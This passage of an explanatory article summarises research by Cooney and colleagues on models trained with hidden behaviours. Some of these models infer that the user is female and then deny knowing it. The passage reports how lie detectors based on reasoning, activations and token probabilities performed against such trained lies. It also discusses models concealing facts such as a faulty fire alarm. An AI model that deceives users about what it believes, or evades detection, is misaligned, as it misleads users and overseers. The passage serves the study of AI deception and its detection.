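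Cooney and colleagues looked for such evidence by training 13 models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models treat every user as female but deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to a bakery into French, one model reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine "allée". When asked directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender but should deny knowing it, and then does so. The belief appears in the reasoning just before the denial, so it is local enough to meet the definition.

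However, the training examples included such reasoning, so the model might only be reproducing a pattern. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested the gender models on new tasks where the user's gender mattered but wasn't the subject of the question. The models built on Qwen 3.6 27B behaved as intended in 78% of cases, and the models built on the older Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%. So even researchers who require only a local belief looked to other tasks for evidence of it. They can study only those lies for which they can find a contrary belief somewhere, because without one they can't call a statement a lie.

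They then tested lie detectors on the 13 models and scored each detector by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest replies it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. A language model that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the belief. The three detectors that used activations or token probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts had told the original models to lie. Perhaps trained lies and prompted lies differ internally, or some of the trained denials are closer to reflexes. In either case, a detector that works on one kind of lie may fail on another.

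A local belief can justify accusing a model of lying, but it doesn't help us much to predict what the model will do next. If the hotel model lied about the pool, its owner would want to know whether it would also hide a faulty fire alarm from an inspector. That depends on whether the model would act on information about the alarm, and on a reason to conceal it, in a different conversation. Cooney and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many contexts, because otherwise they could not carry out a coherent plan undetected.
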